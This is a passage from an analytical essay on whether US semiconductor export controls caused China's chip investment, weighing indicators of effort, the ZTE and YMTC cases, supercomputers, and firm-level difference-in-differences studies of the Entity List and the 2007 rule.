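The rules of November 2026 on renting chips abroad may soon separate spending from effort even further. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that the company might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, and that capital spending might fall somewhat, while it invested more actively in domestic chips (钛媒体, 2026, *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*). Measured by total capex, Alibaba's effort would then appear to decline just as its effort to replace foreign chips was increasing. Tencent expects its spending to stay near its peak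 through 2027. Its president, Martin Lau, nevertheless admitted that the next model would take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

### Which indicators are hard to fake

An indicator is hard to fake if it takes resources to produce and outsiders can check it. The evidence of Chinese effort ranks roughly as follows by how hard it is to fake, though the middle of the order is debatable.

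| Indicator, easiest to fake first | Did it change after April 2018? |
|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches | More urgent, but on an old theme |
| Targets in plans | Little |
| Announced funds | Larger in yuan, fairly steady as a share of GDP |
| Subsidies paid | Probably larger, and aimed more at replacing foreign suppliers |
| Large companies' AI spending | Yes, but mostly years later |
| Purchases of foreign chips and machines | Yes, with clear signs of stockpiling |
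| Accepting worse or costlier supplies | Yes |

Speeches take very little effort, and a Chinese leader who talks about self-reliance addresses several audiences. Local officials learn from it which projects will win funding. Foreign governments may hear a warning that further controls will backfire, which Beijing wants them to believe whether or not it is true.

In a speech in late 2018, Xi said that protectionism was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". According to CSIS, Chinese state media then removed "self-reliance" from their international editions because Made in China 2025 had already caused a backlash abroad. Since state media hid the phrase from foreigners, it was unlikely to be a bluff aimed at them. Its removal also makes counts of the phrase in English-language state media too low for 2018 and creates a misleading jump in 2020, when Xi returned to blunter language.

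FPRI counts the word "technology" 55 times in the report to the Party congress of October 2022, up from 34 times in the 2017 report. The emphasis did change, but word counts do not measure spending. Some of the language was also older than the 2022 report. In November 2018, Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told legislators that the ZTE ban proved the importance of "core-, high-, and foundational" technologies, a phrase that is the Chinese short name for the chip and software megaproject of 2006.

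A better sign of changed thinking is a series of articles that the science ministry's newspaper began publishing in July 2018, only about three months after the ZTE ban. The articles described 35 technologies, seven of them in semiconductors, for which China depended on foreign suppliers it could not easily replace. Governments seldom publicize their weaknesses in such detail.

Officials can set targets almost as easily as they can give speeches. They can choose a percentage for a date ten years away, by which time most of them will have moved to other jobs. Earlier targets are also hard to compare with later ones because of the secrecy that followed the backlash against Made in China 2025. CSIS believes the plan remained central to Chinese industrial policy after leaders stopped mentioning it, so a shortage of published targets after 2018 does not mean that China had given them up.

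Reported figures for chip funds can overstate the money available at the time. After the controls of October 2022, news reports described a package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) for the chip industry. The government never announced it, and in January 2023 Bloomberg's sources said that the plan was on pause. The third Big Fund, about a third of that size, was not legally established until May 2024. FPRI writes that China added $40 billion to its chip investment in 2023, but that year the press had only reported that officials were planning the fund. Even after the fund was established, most of the money was still a promise, since the large state banks among its investors told their shareholders that they expected to pay in their contributions within ten years.

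Subsidies that companies received are better evidence, because listed companies have to report them, though a subsidy can still produce nothing. CSIS finds that Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone.

The best-known example is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or HSMC. Its founders, who had no record in chipmaking, set it up with a district government in Wuhan in November 2017. They promised 14 nm and later 7 nm chips and a total investment of 128 billion yuan, nearly as much as the first Big Fund had raised for the whole country. In 2019 they hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive. That December the company held a ceremony to welcome an advanced DUV machine from ASML, and within weeks it had pledged the machine as collateral for a bank loan. In July 2020 the district warned that the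 project was short of money and might stall. The local government took it over that November, and early in 2021 the company, which had never sold a chip, told its remaining staff to leave.

The district counted about 15 billion yuan of investment in HSMC by the end of 2019, roughly 12 per cent of the sum announced, and none of it led to commercial production. We cannot infer from one failure what share of all Chinese chip subsidies was wasted. HSMC was founded five months before the ZTE ban, so the controls did not cause its founding, although the anxiety that followed may have helped it attract money and staff.

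Duchâtel and colleagues would object to treating all such waste as a sign of weakness. They argue that China deliberately funds too many competitors, lets the weaker ones fail and ends up with strong survivors, as it did in electric cars. This is plausible for companies that build working factories and lose customers to better ones, but HSMC never got far enough to compete.

The AI spending of Alibaba and Tencent ranks higher because it appears in published accounts and their shareholders bear the cost. Alibaba's capital spending rose by 75 per cent in the quarter to June 2026 while its profit fell by 76 per cent, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). In the following quarter, the company paid out 34.5 billion yuan more in cash than it took in. ByteDance's figures rank lower, alongside the announced funds, until someone can check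 them.

Purchases of foreign machines are even harder to fake, because the sellers report them too. CSIS used the accounts of American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to track their sales in China. In every year from 2016 to 2024, the three largest American firms' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere. That growth began before the ZTE ban, but the motive for some of the buying changed afterwards. Chip industry executives told CSIS that they called their Chinese customers' orders "non-market demand" because the customers, expecting possible future restrictions, were buying far more than they currently needed.

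Investment figures count chipmaking machines whether or not they have been installed. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and CSIS concludes that many of the machines were probably still waiting for installation. Stockpiling also moves spending from later years to earlier ones, so it exaggerates the rise in effort and will exaggerate any later fall. Spending on stockpiles is an even weaker measure of localization, since the money goes to foreign suppliers.

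Willingness to give up something useful is the hardest sign of commitment to fake. YMTC made such a sacrifice when it reassigned hundreds of staff to replace American suppliers. Duchâtel and colleagues describe another, a November 2025 order that state-funded data centres use only Chinese AI chips. Builders had to remove foreign chips from any site that was less than 30 per cent complete, while officials judged more advanced projects case by case. The order seems unlikely to be just for show, because the operators have to live with the results. But where the Chinese replacements are slower, it also leaves China with less computing power than it could have had.

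## How much of the investment the controls caused

Caixin Global says American pressure since 2018 triggered rapid growth among Chinese makers of chip equipment and materials. It also says these industries have grown by more than 20 per cent a year since the late 2000s. At 20 per cent a year, an industry grows to about 3.6 times its original size in seven years, so a comparison of 2018 with 2025 would show a boom even if the controls had no effect.

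Any estimate of how much investment the controls caused depends on an assumption about how much China would have invested without them. The usual mistake is to assume, without saying so, that investment would have stayed at its 2018 level.

### Why investment might have risen anyway

China could simply have been carrying out its earlier strategy. The Washington think tank FDD, which supports the controls, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that Xi's demand for self-reliance "predates U.S. semiconductor controls and is not a response to U.S. policy". The plans and funds of 2006 to 2017 prove that the demand predates the controls, but they do not rule out a response to U.S. policy, because a government can pursue an old goal harder for a new reason.

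The old strategy also fell behind schedule. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that Chinese-made chips met about 30 per cent of domestic consumption in 2025, against a target of 70 per cent. A fair estimate of what would have happened without the controls should therefore be based on China's past performance rather than its past targets.

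Observers have also identified four different turning points in China's move to self-reliance over about twenty years, so the country may just have been following a trend. Wei Shaojun dates the turn to 1999. Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war* says that Beijing has seen dependence on American technology as a security threat since 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American companies took part in government surveillance. American Affairs identifies a "new turning point" in the chip guidelines, fund and plan of 2014 and 2015. CSIS dates it to the ZTE ban of 2018.

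Chinese patents show one such trend. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) translated the titles and abstracts of 6.4 million Chinese patents and searched 38 million scientific papers for the same technical phrases. They divided the credit for each phrase among the countries whose scientists had published it. Between 2000 and 2025, China's share rose from 1 to 26 per cent and the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent, with China overtaking the United States in 2021.

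China's share rose by an average of one percentage point a year over the whole period. At a steady pace, it would have risen by seven points between 2018 and 2025 even without the controls. The crossing came three years after the controls began, but that timing alone doesn't show that they caused it.

The patent figures are limited evidence of dependence. A shared phrase does not prove that the inventor learned anything from the paper, and China's share would rise even if inventors read at random, because Chinese scientists now publish so much more. Chen and Esposito also did not set out to test the effect of chip controls. Their figures do show a large movement towards self-reliance that was under way long before 2018, in a field where the ZTE ban is not needed to explain it.

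The worldwide AI boom explains the recent surge in spending on data centres better than the controls do, since spending surged in the United States too. But it cannot explain what happened before late 2022, including the tax exemptions of 2020 and YMTC's search for new suppliers.

The boom and the denial also work together, so it is hard to separate their effects. The boom gives Alibaba a reason to buy AI chips, and the denial pushes it towards buying them from Huawei. There would have been few orders without the boom, and Nvidia would probably have won most of them if it had been allowed to compete freely. Someone could therefore truthfully attribute most of Huawei's AI chip sales to either cause, and the two shares would add up to more than 100 per cent.

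Strategic rivalry may lie behind both the controls and the investment, with the United States restricting chips because it fears the Chinese military and China funding its own because it fears the United States. Rivalry can lead a government to invest even when no one is denying it technology. The United States authorised about $52.7 billion for its domestic chip industry in 2022, though China was not withholding advanced chips from it. Some of China's aims also go beyond replacing what it might lose. CSIS reports that in April 2020 Xi called for making international supply chains more dependent on China so that it could deter others from cutting off supplies.

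Any estimate of how much investment the controls caused depends on the alternative it assumes. If there had been no controls because the two countries were friends, China would presumably have invested much less in chips. If Washington had been just as hostile but had kept selling, China might have invested about as much as it did. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the controls, but it is harder to imagine because the controls were among the main reasons Chinese companies thought Washington was hostile.

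### Controls that answered Chinese plans

The United States also imposed some controls partly because China was already investing. In June 2019 it added the Chinese computer maker Sugon and a military computing institute in Wuxi to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) describes them and a military university already on the list as "leading China's development of exascale high performance computing". An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion operations a second.

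According to CSIS, when the Biden administration issued the October 2022 rules, it believed that China would seek independence in chips whatever the United States did, and it wanted to make that attempt fail. A senior American official told CSIS that even before those rules, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven". The official had an interest in saying so, because it implies that the new rules could not provoke much more effort. But plans China made years earlier support the general point that it was already seeking independence.

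If American officials target the companies and technologies where Chinese effort is growing fastest, investment in them will be unusually high even if the controls add nothing. A simple comparison of controlled and uncontrolled sectors would then exaggerate how much investment the controls caused.

The same selection also biases comparisons of capability, but in the opposite direction, because the United States mostly controls technologies that are very hard to make. China would lag in those even without the controls.

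Controls and domestic investment can also cause each other. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Huawei stepped up its own chip design, and the department cited that effort when it tightened the rules in 2020. Whether the controls appear to have caused the Chinese effort or resulted from it therefore depends on whether the account starts in 2019 or 2020.

### Allen's test with eight equipment makers

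In work for CSIS, Gregory Allen looked for the effect of the controls in the research and development spending reported by the eight largest listed Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. If the controls had caused a boom, this spending should have grown modestly before them and much faster afterwards.

The companies' accounts show that they spent little on research at first, and that this spending grew extraordinarily fast from 2015, three years before the ZTE ban. Growth was very high both before and after the controls started. It has slowed somewhat since 2021, though the companies still increase their spending by large amounts each year. Allen concludes that these figures do not fit a simple story in which export controls caused a boom.

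He gives two possible reasons for the slowdown. One is the loss of foreign help under the controls of 2022 and 2023. The other is that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling so many foreign machines ahead of future bans that they temporarily needed fewer Chinese ones. If stockpiling is the reason, the slowdown is itself a result of the controls and will pass once the stockpiling ends.

Growth rates usually fall as an industry matures, because companies that start very small can double their spending in a year and large companies seldom do. The fall since 2021 is therefore weak evidence that the controls held toolmakers back. Likewise, steady growth between 2018 and 2021 does not rule out a positive effect, since growth might have slowed sooner without the controls. The figures refute the claim that Chinese toolmaking accelerated because of denial, but they do not show whether denial raised research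 spending by a fifth or not at all.

Market figures support Allen's distinction between wanting domestic equipment and actually replacing foreign suppliers. In 2023, five years after the ZTE ban, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 per cent by value of the equipment that customers in China bought. The research firm Bernstein put the share at 15 per cent. Nearly all the equipment from Chinese toolmakers was for making older kinds of chips.

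Allen's comparison with solar power and electric cars, which advanced faster without any controls, supports the distinction. According to a Chinese state newspaper he quotes, Tesla's Shanghai factory gets more than 95 per cent of its parts locally, and more than 60 of its Chinese suppliers now serve Tesla worldwide.

Solar power is the closer comparison, because some of the machines used to make solar cells resemble those for making and processing silicon wafers for chips. Naura sells to both industries. China dominates solar equipment but remains far behind in advanced chip equipment, which Allen attributes mainly to the much greater complexity of chipmaking machines. In support, he cites a September 2024 review in which Bernstein expected China to beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials.

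Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* is harsher, counting semiconductors as the only one of the ten priority areas in Made in China 2025 where the government missed its targets. Chips were always going to be the hardest of the ten, so the missed target alone does not prove that the American restrictions work, as some analysts believe, or that China will catch up in time, as others do. The solar and car industries also do not show how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without technology denial.

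Allen admits several gaps in his data. Naura also makes equipment for batteries and solar cells, and its accounts do not list research spending on that equipment separately. Industry sources told him the equipment brings in about 18 per cent of Naura's revenue. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the main Chinese maker of lithography machines, is missing because it does not publish its figures. The equipment companies that Huawei recently set up are also missing.

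Allen thinks the overall picture is probably right despite these gaps, but the absence of Huawei is more serious than that suggests. Huawei lost its foreign suppliers earlier and more completely than almost any other Chinese company, so its equipment research is among the most likely in China to have been caused by the controls. There are signs that this research is substantial. Huawei filed a patent on EUV lithography in 2022, and the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that a former ASML employee who had stolen technical secrets now worked there. Allen's data would miss all of this research, and so probably understate how much the controls caused.

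Allen also imagines the United States letting China buy as many American nuclear submarines as it wanted. China would buy some, take them apart to learn how they work, and keep funding its own shipyards, because it could never trust the offer to last. He infers that no American policy would persuade China to give up its chip equipment industry either.

This argument is persuasive about the Chinese government, the only customer for a Chinese submarine. But most people who choose chipmaking machines are managers with production targets, and before 2018 they generally chose foreign ones. The best argument that the controls mattered is about those managers.

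### ZTE and the customers who changed their minds

The ZTE ban followed years of dispute over the company's illegal sales to Iran. ZTE paid a $1.2 billion fine in 2017, and American officials then caught it breaking the settlement. When the United States cut off ZTE's supply of American chips in April 2018, the company could not make its phones and announced that it would have to shut down. Fulco recounts that the ban endangered 75,000 jobs until Trump reversed it that July after a personal request from Xi.

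Many people in China had thought of their country as a technological leader. The ban showed them that one of its most successful companies could go from rapid growth to near-bankruptcy within months because of a decision in Washington. In May 2018 Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said that China could not compete properly without chips and operating systems, however advanced its mobile payments were. By September 2020 Xi was comparing the urgency of technological independence to that of China's nuclear weapons programme.

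CSIS concludes that the ban led directly to a major shift in Chinese strategic thinking. It cites these speeches, the ministry newspaper's series on foreign dependence, and the new direction of subsidies. It also says that the ZTE ban was not the only cause. Within about two years, China faced American action against Huawei and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, the loss of EUV machines, and a trade war. We can be fairly confident that American pressure changed minds in Beijing, but much less confident about how much any one measure contributed.

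A change of mind among managers may have mattered more, because the government already wanted domestic chips. According to CSIS, the government spent decades pressing Chinese companies to buy them, with disappointing results. Explaining why companies had resisted local equipment, a manager at a Chinese chipmaker asked Nikkei Asia, "Who would bother to use and try these local-made machines" when they might harm production quality? The manager said that the threat of sanctions had made producers look for domestic alternatives, which finally gave local toolmakers a chance to practise.

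By early 2021, Chinese chipmakers were ordering more from local equipment makers. Hwatsing, whose machines polish silicon wafers, had been a third choice at best but now supplied SMIC, Hua Hong and YMTC. A manager at Kingstone, which makes machines that implant charged atoms in silicon, said the company's capacity was fully booked for the year. Naura's profit had risen more than 73 per cent in 2020. An executive told Nikkei that, although there was no published rule, everyone in the industry understood that new production lines should use at least 30 per cent local equipment.

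Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell base their case on the rise in Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market. They say that these companies held only 10 to 15 per cent before the controls tightened, despite state support since 2014, because customers did not want their machines. The share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above the Made in China 2025 target of 30 per cent. In etching and thin-film deposition, it reached 40 per cent.

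In their view, the controls helped toolmakers find customers who would run an unproven machine, report its faults and commit to buying the next version. Government subsidies could pay for the machine but could not make a chipmaker risk its output on it. Doubts about foreign supply gave chipmakers a reason to take that risk. This is plausible, and Allen's figures on research spending would not capture most of the benefit, because it comes from using the machines.

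The market shares are weaker evidence than the mechanism, partly because of their timing. Allen's figures for 2023 (9.6 or 15 per cent) are within the range that Shivakumar and colleagues give for the years before the controls, so most of the increase came more than five years after ZTE and more than a year after October 2022. The delay could reflect the time chipmakers need to test and trust new machines. But the increase could also reflect better products or instructions from the government, which reportedly told telecoms operators in 2024 to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

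Stockpiling also distorts the domestic share of equipment purchases. Suppose that Chinese chipmakers stockpile for a year, buying $45 billion of foreign machines and $5 billion of domestic ones, a domestic share of 10 per cent. The next year they need fewer foreign machines and buy only $20 billion of them, while domestic sales stay at $5 billion. The domestic share doubles to 20 per cent, although Chinese toolmakers have sold no more than before. These numbers are invented, and real Chinese toolmakers did increase their sales. But before 2024 chipmakers were buying far more foreign equipment than they needed, so the end of that stockpiling probably explains some of the later rise in the domestic share.

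### YMTC and the effect that came early

According to Nikkei Asia, YMTC searched thoroughly for new suppliers from 2019, before any significant American control applied to it. More than 800 people, some from its local suppliers, traced the origin of everything in the production process, down to screws and bearings. YMTC scored each supplier for geopolitical risk and sent engineers to check that toolmakers had told the truth about their parts. After the Wuhan lockdown of 2020, hundreds of engineers worked on site in three shifts a day to replace as many foreign tools as they could.

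Pan reports in *China's top memory chip maker YMTC denies report* that YMTC denied the story, saying it was committed to the global supply chain and did not want to exclude partners from any region. Nikkei's sources were anonymous, so the figure of 800 is uncertain. However, YMTC had a strong motive to deny the report, since it was still buying American machines and did not want to attract Washington's attention. Industry sources also told CSIS that YMTC had studied where American toolmakers got their foreign components and had started trying to buy from those suppliers directly.

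YMTC's search did not quickly end its dependence on foreign equipment. In September 2020 its head of supply chain management, Zheng Jiuli, said that more than 80 per cent of its equipment came from the United States and Japan, according to The Star's *China's top memory chipmaker can't wean itself off US for now* (2020). Zheng said Chinese suppliers had made progress in etching, cleaning and coating, but there were too few of them to replace all the foreign equipment. In 2021 YMTC was still building production lines with American machines while it worked on alternatives. Its experience fits Allen's distinction between wanting to localize and managing to do it.

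YMTC also shows how anticipation can hide an effect from a before-and-after test. Suppose, for illustration, that a company like it would have assigned 100 people to finding domestic suppliers if denial had never been a threat. Because it fears denial, it raises the number to 800 in 2019, then adds 50 more when controls hit it in October 2022. A researcher who compares 2021 with 2023 finds an increase of 50. The actual effect of denial is 750, because the company had already added the other 700 people before 2021.

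A comparison with companies that were not subject to the controls does not necessarily solve this problem. If those companies feared controls just as much, they raised their effort too, and the comparison again shows almost no effect. The researcher could start from 2017, before the ZTE ban, to include the effect of that fear. But the longer period also includes the trade war, the pandemic and the AI boom, any of which might have changed what companies did.

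Allen's evidence from the toolmakers is less exposed to this problem than a test based on October 2022 would be. The toolmakers' research spending was already growing very fast in 2015 to 2017, and the later ban on ZTE cannot explain that growth because nobody expected the ban.

### A supercomputer that was coming anyway

In June 2016 China's Sunway TaihuLight became the world's fastest supercomputer. It ran the standard speed test at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion operations a second, nearly three times as fast as the previous leader, China's Tianhe-2. Unlike Tianhe-2, it used only Chinese processors.

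In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputer centres. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps to compile the world ranking of supercomputers, linked the ban to China's TaihuLight supercomputer in an interview for the SC16 supercomputing conference (2016). He said that when the Commerce Department blocked the exports, China invested heavily in research and replaced Intel's chips with its own designs. TaihuLight soon became a popular example of a ban that backfired.

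China was developing the processor family behind TaihuLight before the embargo, so the dates do not support the claim that the controls prompted that work. TaihuLight's SW26010 was the fourth generation of ShenWei processors, which go back to at least 2006, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). TaihuLight's developer had used the third generation in a 2011 supercomputer. In *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) judged that the embargo "probably didn't impact the TaihuLight timeline" because the machine was already due to get the new ShenWei chips.

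The refusal was not aimed at the Wuxi centre that housed TaihuLight. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) names the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, whose machines American officials believed had a role in nuclear weapons work. The United States added the Wuxi centre to the list only in April 2021 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

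The refusal affected Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou that NUDT had planned to upgrade with Intel's new Xeon Phi chips. TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* says the aim was to have the world's first supercomputer above 100 petaflops in 2016. After Intel failed to get a licence, NUDT turned to a Chinese chip called the Matrix-2000, which Feldman (2017) calls a "plan B" in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*. That upgrade was still in progress in September 2017.

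| | Planned upgrade with Intel chips | Upgrade with Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected date | 2016 | Under way in September 2017 |
| Theoretical peak speed | More than 110 petaflops | 95 petaflops |

The 110-petaflop figure comes from WikiChip's *Matrix-2000*, a page on a technical wiki. According to the same page, NUDT had been planning the Matrix-2000 before the refusal and then accelerated its development. If so, the denial brought forward a Chinese chip but left China with a later and slower computer than it would otherwise have had. Feldman thought in 2016 that, with the Intel chips, Tianhe-2 would probably have reached the 100-petaflop range well before TaihuLight.

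The longer record gives more support to the view that denial backfires. Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) describes a machine in Shenzhen that reached 2.198 exaflops, more than twenty times TaihuLight's speed. El Capitan, the fastest American machine in the report's comparison, had reached 1.809 exaflops. LineShine uses a custom Chinese processor, and its developers started work on the hardware in 2023, two years after the United States put the Shenzhen centre on the Entity List.

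In this case, at least, the denial came before the project and applied to the centre that hosts LineShine. But China was already planning an exascale computer for 2020 when Dongarra spoke in 2016, before the centre was listed. The order of events alone therefore does not show that China built LineShine sooner because of the controls. Dongarra does not identify the company that made the processor or the manufacturing process, so it is also unclear how much LineShine depends on foreign suppliers.

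### Evidence that would settle more of the question

A sudden rise in investment above its trend would be good evidence that the controls caused it, if the rise came when companies learned of the danger. If research spending at toolmakers had grown steadily for years and then jumped within months of the Huawei listing, the earlier strategy would be a poor explanation for the jump. Allen's data do not show such a jump, but annual totals for eight companies could easily miss a modest one. Monthly orders or job advertisements would be more revealing.

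Sectors that resemble chipmaking in difficulty and state support, but where nobody feared denial, would also be a useful comparison. Solar panels and electric cars are too easy to make, and hardly anyone in a strategic Chinese industry can have felt safe after ZTE. Comparisons within chipmaking are more promising. Shivakumar and colleagues think the recent gains of Chinese toolmakers probably come mostly from machines for older chips, many of which American companies could still legally sell to China. Customers therefore mostly had a choice, and may have bought Chinese machines because they feared future denial, because the government ordered them to or because the machines had become good value. Studies of individual firms can separate some of these motives.

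Internal documents can show a motive more directly. YMTC, for example, reportedly scored American parts as riskier than Japanese or European ones. A company that only wanted to meet a national target for domestic content would have had no reason to rank one foreign country above another, so the scores make sense only if YMTC feared the US government in particular. Budget papers from the Big Fund or the State Council could show whether officials had asked for the same money before April 2018, but the Chinese government is unlikely to publish them.

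Easing controls is another way to test how much investment they caused, because investment made only in response to denial should shrink when denial ends. Trump lifted the ZTE ban after three months, and the Chinese effort continued. The ban may never have mattered much, or three months may have been enough to destroy Chinese trust permanently. If fear of being cut off persists after a control is lifted, any drop in investment will show only the reversible part of the control's effect.

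After the United States licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in 2026, Beijing at first kept Chinese companies from buying the chip. In July it planned to let a few companies buy limited numbers because domestic chips could not meet the near-term need for computing power, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). Companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in a single quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

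The companies went back to the foreign product as soon as both governments let them, which suggests that denial was a large part of their reason for buying domestic chips. The government continued to favour domestic chips even when better ones were available, as the submarine argument predicts. We cannot tell from either response what would happen if Chinese buyers believed that American supply would last. They have had no reason to believe that since 2018, and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping in November 2026 does not give them one.

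## What studies of Chinese firms found

American controls have hit some Chinese firms much harder than others, and economists have used that difference to estimate the controls' effects. Their results look contradictory. Research spending rose by about half in one study and did not rise in another, while patenting rose in some samples and fell in others.

### Comparing changes in two groups

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The figures below are invented and show average research spending in millions of yuan.

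| | Before the control | After the control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that lost American products | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| Similar firms that did not | 80 | 120 | +40 |

A before-and-after comparison would attribute the affected firms' whole increase of 60, from 100 to 160, to the control. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give an effect of 40, but the affected firms were already spending 20 more at the start. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other group's increase of 40 from the affected firms' increase of 60, which gives an effect of 20. The affected firms would have spent 140 without the control, so it raised their spending by about 14 per cent.

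Comparing affected firms with unaffected ones works only if both groups would have grown by the same amount without the control. Researchers cannot test that directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand and match each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size and history. The comparison is harder because American officials do not choose their targets at random.

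### The 2007 rule and the products that escaped it

The China Military Catch-All Rule of 2007 offers an unusually good comparison group. It required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods that otherwise needed none, if they knew or should have known that the goods were for military use in China. A draft published in 2006 covered 77 categories of physical products. After public comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped 18 and controlled the other 59.

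*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the 18 left uncontrolled. It followed about 10,000 firms to 2013, using customs records, an official survey of manufacturers and patent files.

The rule clearly cut the affected firms' imports of controlled products. Relative to the comparison firms, their imports of these products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent in value, and their imports worldwide fell by 55.4 per cent. They therefore replaced only part of the lost US imports by buying from other countries.

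| Outcome at affected firms | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled products | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

This is the best firm-level evidence that technology denial raises effort, though the increases are smaller in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. In a typical year before 2007, only about a third of the firms reported any research spending and about one in eight applied for a patent. Converted by the study's own method, the 41.3 per cent increase equals about one extra patent application per firm every ten years.

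The results also depend somewhat on the method. When Liu and colleagues matched affected firms with closely similar ones, patenting still rose, but the estimated effect on research spending shrank and was no longer statistically significant. When they instead reweighted the comparison firms so that their earlier record tracked that of the affected firms, research spending rose significantly but total patenting did not. Only the rise in patents related to the controlled products held up in both checks. Both used much smaller samples, so some loss of precision was to be expected.

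The comparison group also has a weakness. BIS considered military usefulness, the size of American exports and availability from other countries when it decided which products to drop. The controlled products included jet engines, computers and telecoms equipment, while those dropped included textile machinery and laboratory reagents. Chinese firms that used computers and telecoms equipment might have increased their research faster after 2007 even without the rule. However, research and patenting in the two groups had moved in parallel before the rule, and the results barely changed when Liu and colleagues adjusted for each industry's trade and tariffs.

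The study provides much less evidence about capability. Sales and capital fell slightly, and the fall in sales was only weakly significant. Profits did not change significantly. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting technological upgrading or higher productivity. They estimate something close to *e*, the earlier model's rise in effort, but not *l*, the loss of conversion.

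### Firms on the Entity List

The Entity List is harsher than the 2007 rule because it covers nearly everything American suppliers sell to a firm, whatever the purpose.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) gives the most severe estimates. All three researchers work for MITRE, a nonprofit organisation that does research for the US government. They compared 149 Chinese firms on the list with other firms in the same industries, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. On average over the five years after listing, revenue was 58 per cent lower, total assets 36 per cent lower and employment 33 per cent lower than the comparison firms' records implied. The revenue loss grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020.

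The firms shrank but mostly did not become less solvent. This is partly because the sample includes only firms that kept reporting accounts for at least three years after listing. If other firms collapsed, they would be missing from the sample, and the study would understate the damage.

The study could also overstate the damage to China as a whole. Albertson and colleagues could not systematically observe whether listed firms had moved business to new, unlisted companies. Chinese competitors may also have picked up listed firms' customers. If a listed firm loses sales of 20 to a competitor in the comparison group, the difference-in-differences estimate is a loss of 40, even though China's total sales have not changed. The 149 firms also averaged only about 640 employees before listing, so their losses are a poor guide to how a much larger firm such as Huawei fared.

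Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found far less damage. They studied manufacturing and information technology firms traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022, and treated every firm in a listed corporate group as affected. In the first year after listing, income did not change significantly. Total assets fell by about 6 per cent, but this result disappeared under another method. Large groups with access to the stock market may withstand the shock better. Albertson and colleagues also describe a decline that worsens over time, and this study covers at most two years of it.

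Hayakawa and Yang also found no significant change in research spending. Their main estimates are small falls, with margins of error that extend to a rise of only about 4 per cent. The alternative method is less precise, and its margin extends to a rise of about 20 per cent. A jump of 50 per cent in the first year is therefore very unlikely, but a modest increase is still possible.

Chinese government subsidies to the firms rose by roughly a quarter in the year of listing, evidently as a response to it. The increase was concentrated among firms facing a presumption of denial. Firms whose suppliers could still get licences case by case built up their inventories instead, presumably because they expected tighter rules. The extra subsidies and stockpiling may have kept existing research going without adding to it.

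### When research intensity rises without more research

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, reported that the Entity List raised research intensity by 16.58 per cent the following year. Like Hayakawa and Yang, they studied manufacturers on the Chinese stock market, so the two findings appear to contradict each other.

Research intensity is research spending relative to a firm's size, so it rises if the firm shrinks and its spending stays the same. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that the fall in assets may fully explain the increase found in earlier studies. Their own figures do not quite support this. If research spending stays the same while assets fall by 6 per cent, the ratio rises by 6.4 per cent, well short of the 16.58 per cent increase. The rest could come from a real increase in research or from the choice of comparison firms. According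 to Hayakawa and Yang, the 2024 study also found an increase in research spending itself, but did not correct for the way the United States selects its targets.

Firms with high labour productivity and large subsidies were more likely to be listed, and they may well have already been increasing their research faster than other firms. Hayakawa and Yang matched firms on these characteristics, which makes their result a more credible estimate of the effect of listing.

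Hu and colleagues nevertheless found "little or negative effect" on innovation output. If their estimate is right, sanctioned firms put more into research but got no more innovation out of it, at least at first. This would be a clear case of effort rising while a smaller share of it produced results, although one year is often too short for research to lead to a patent.

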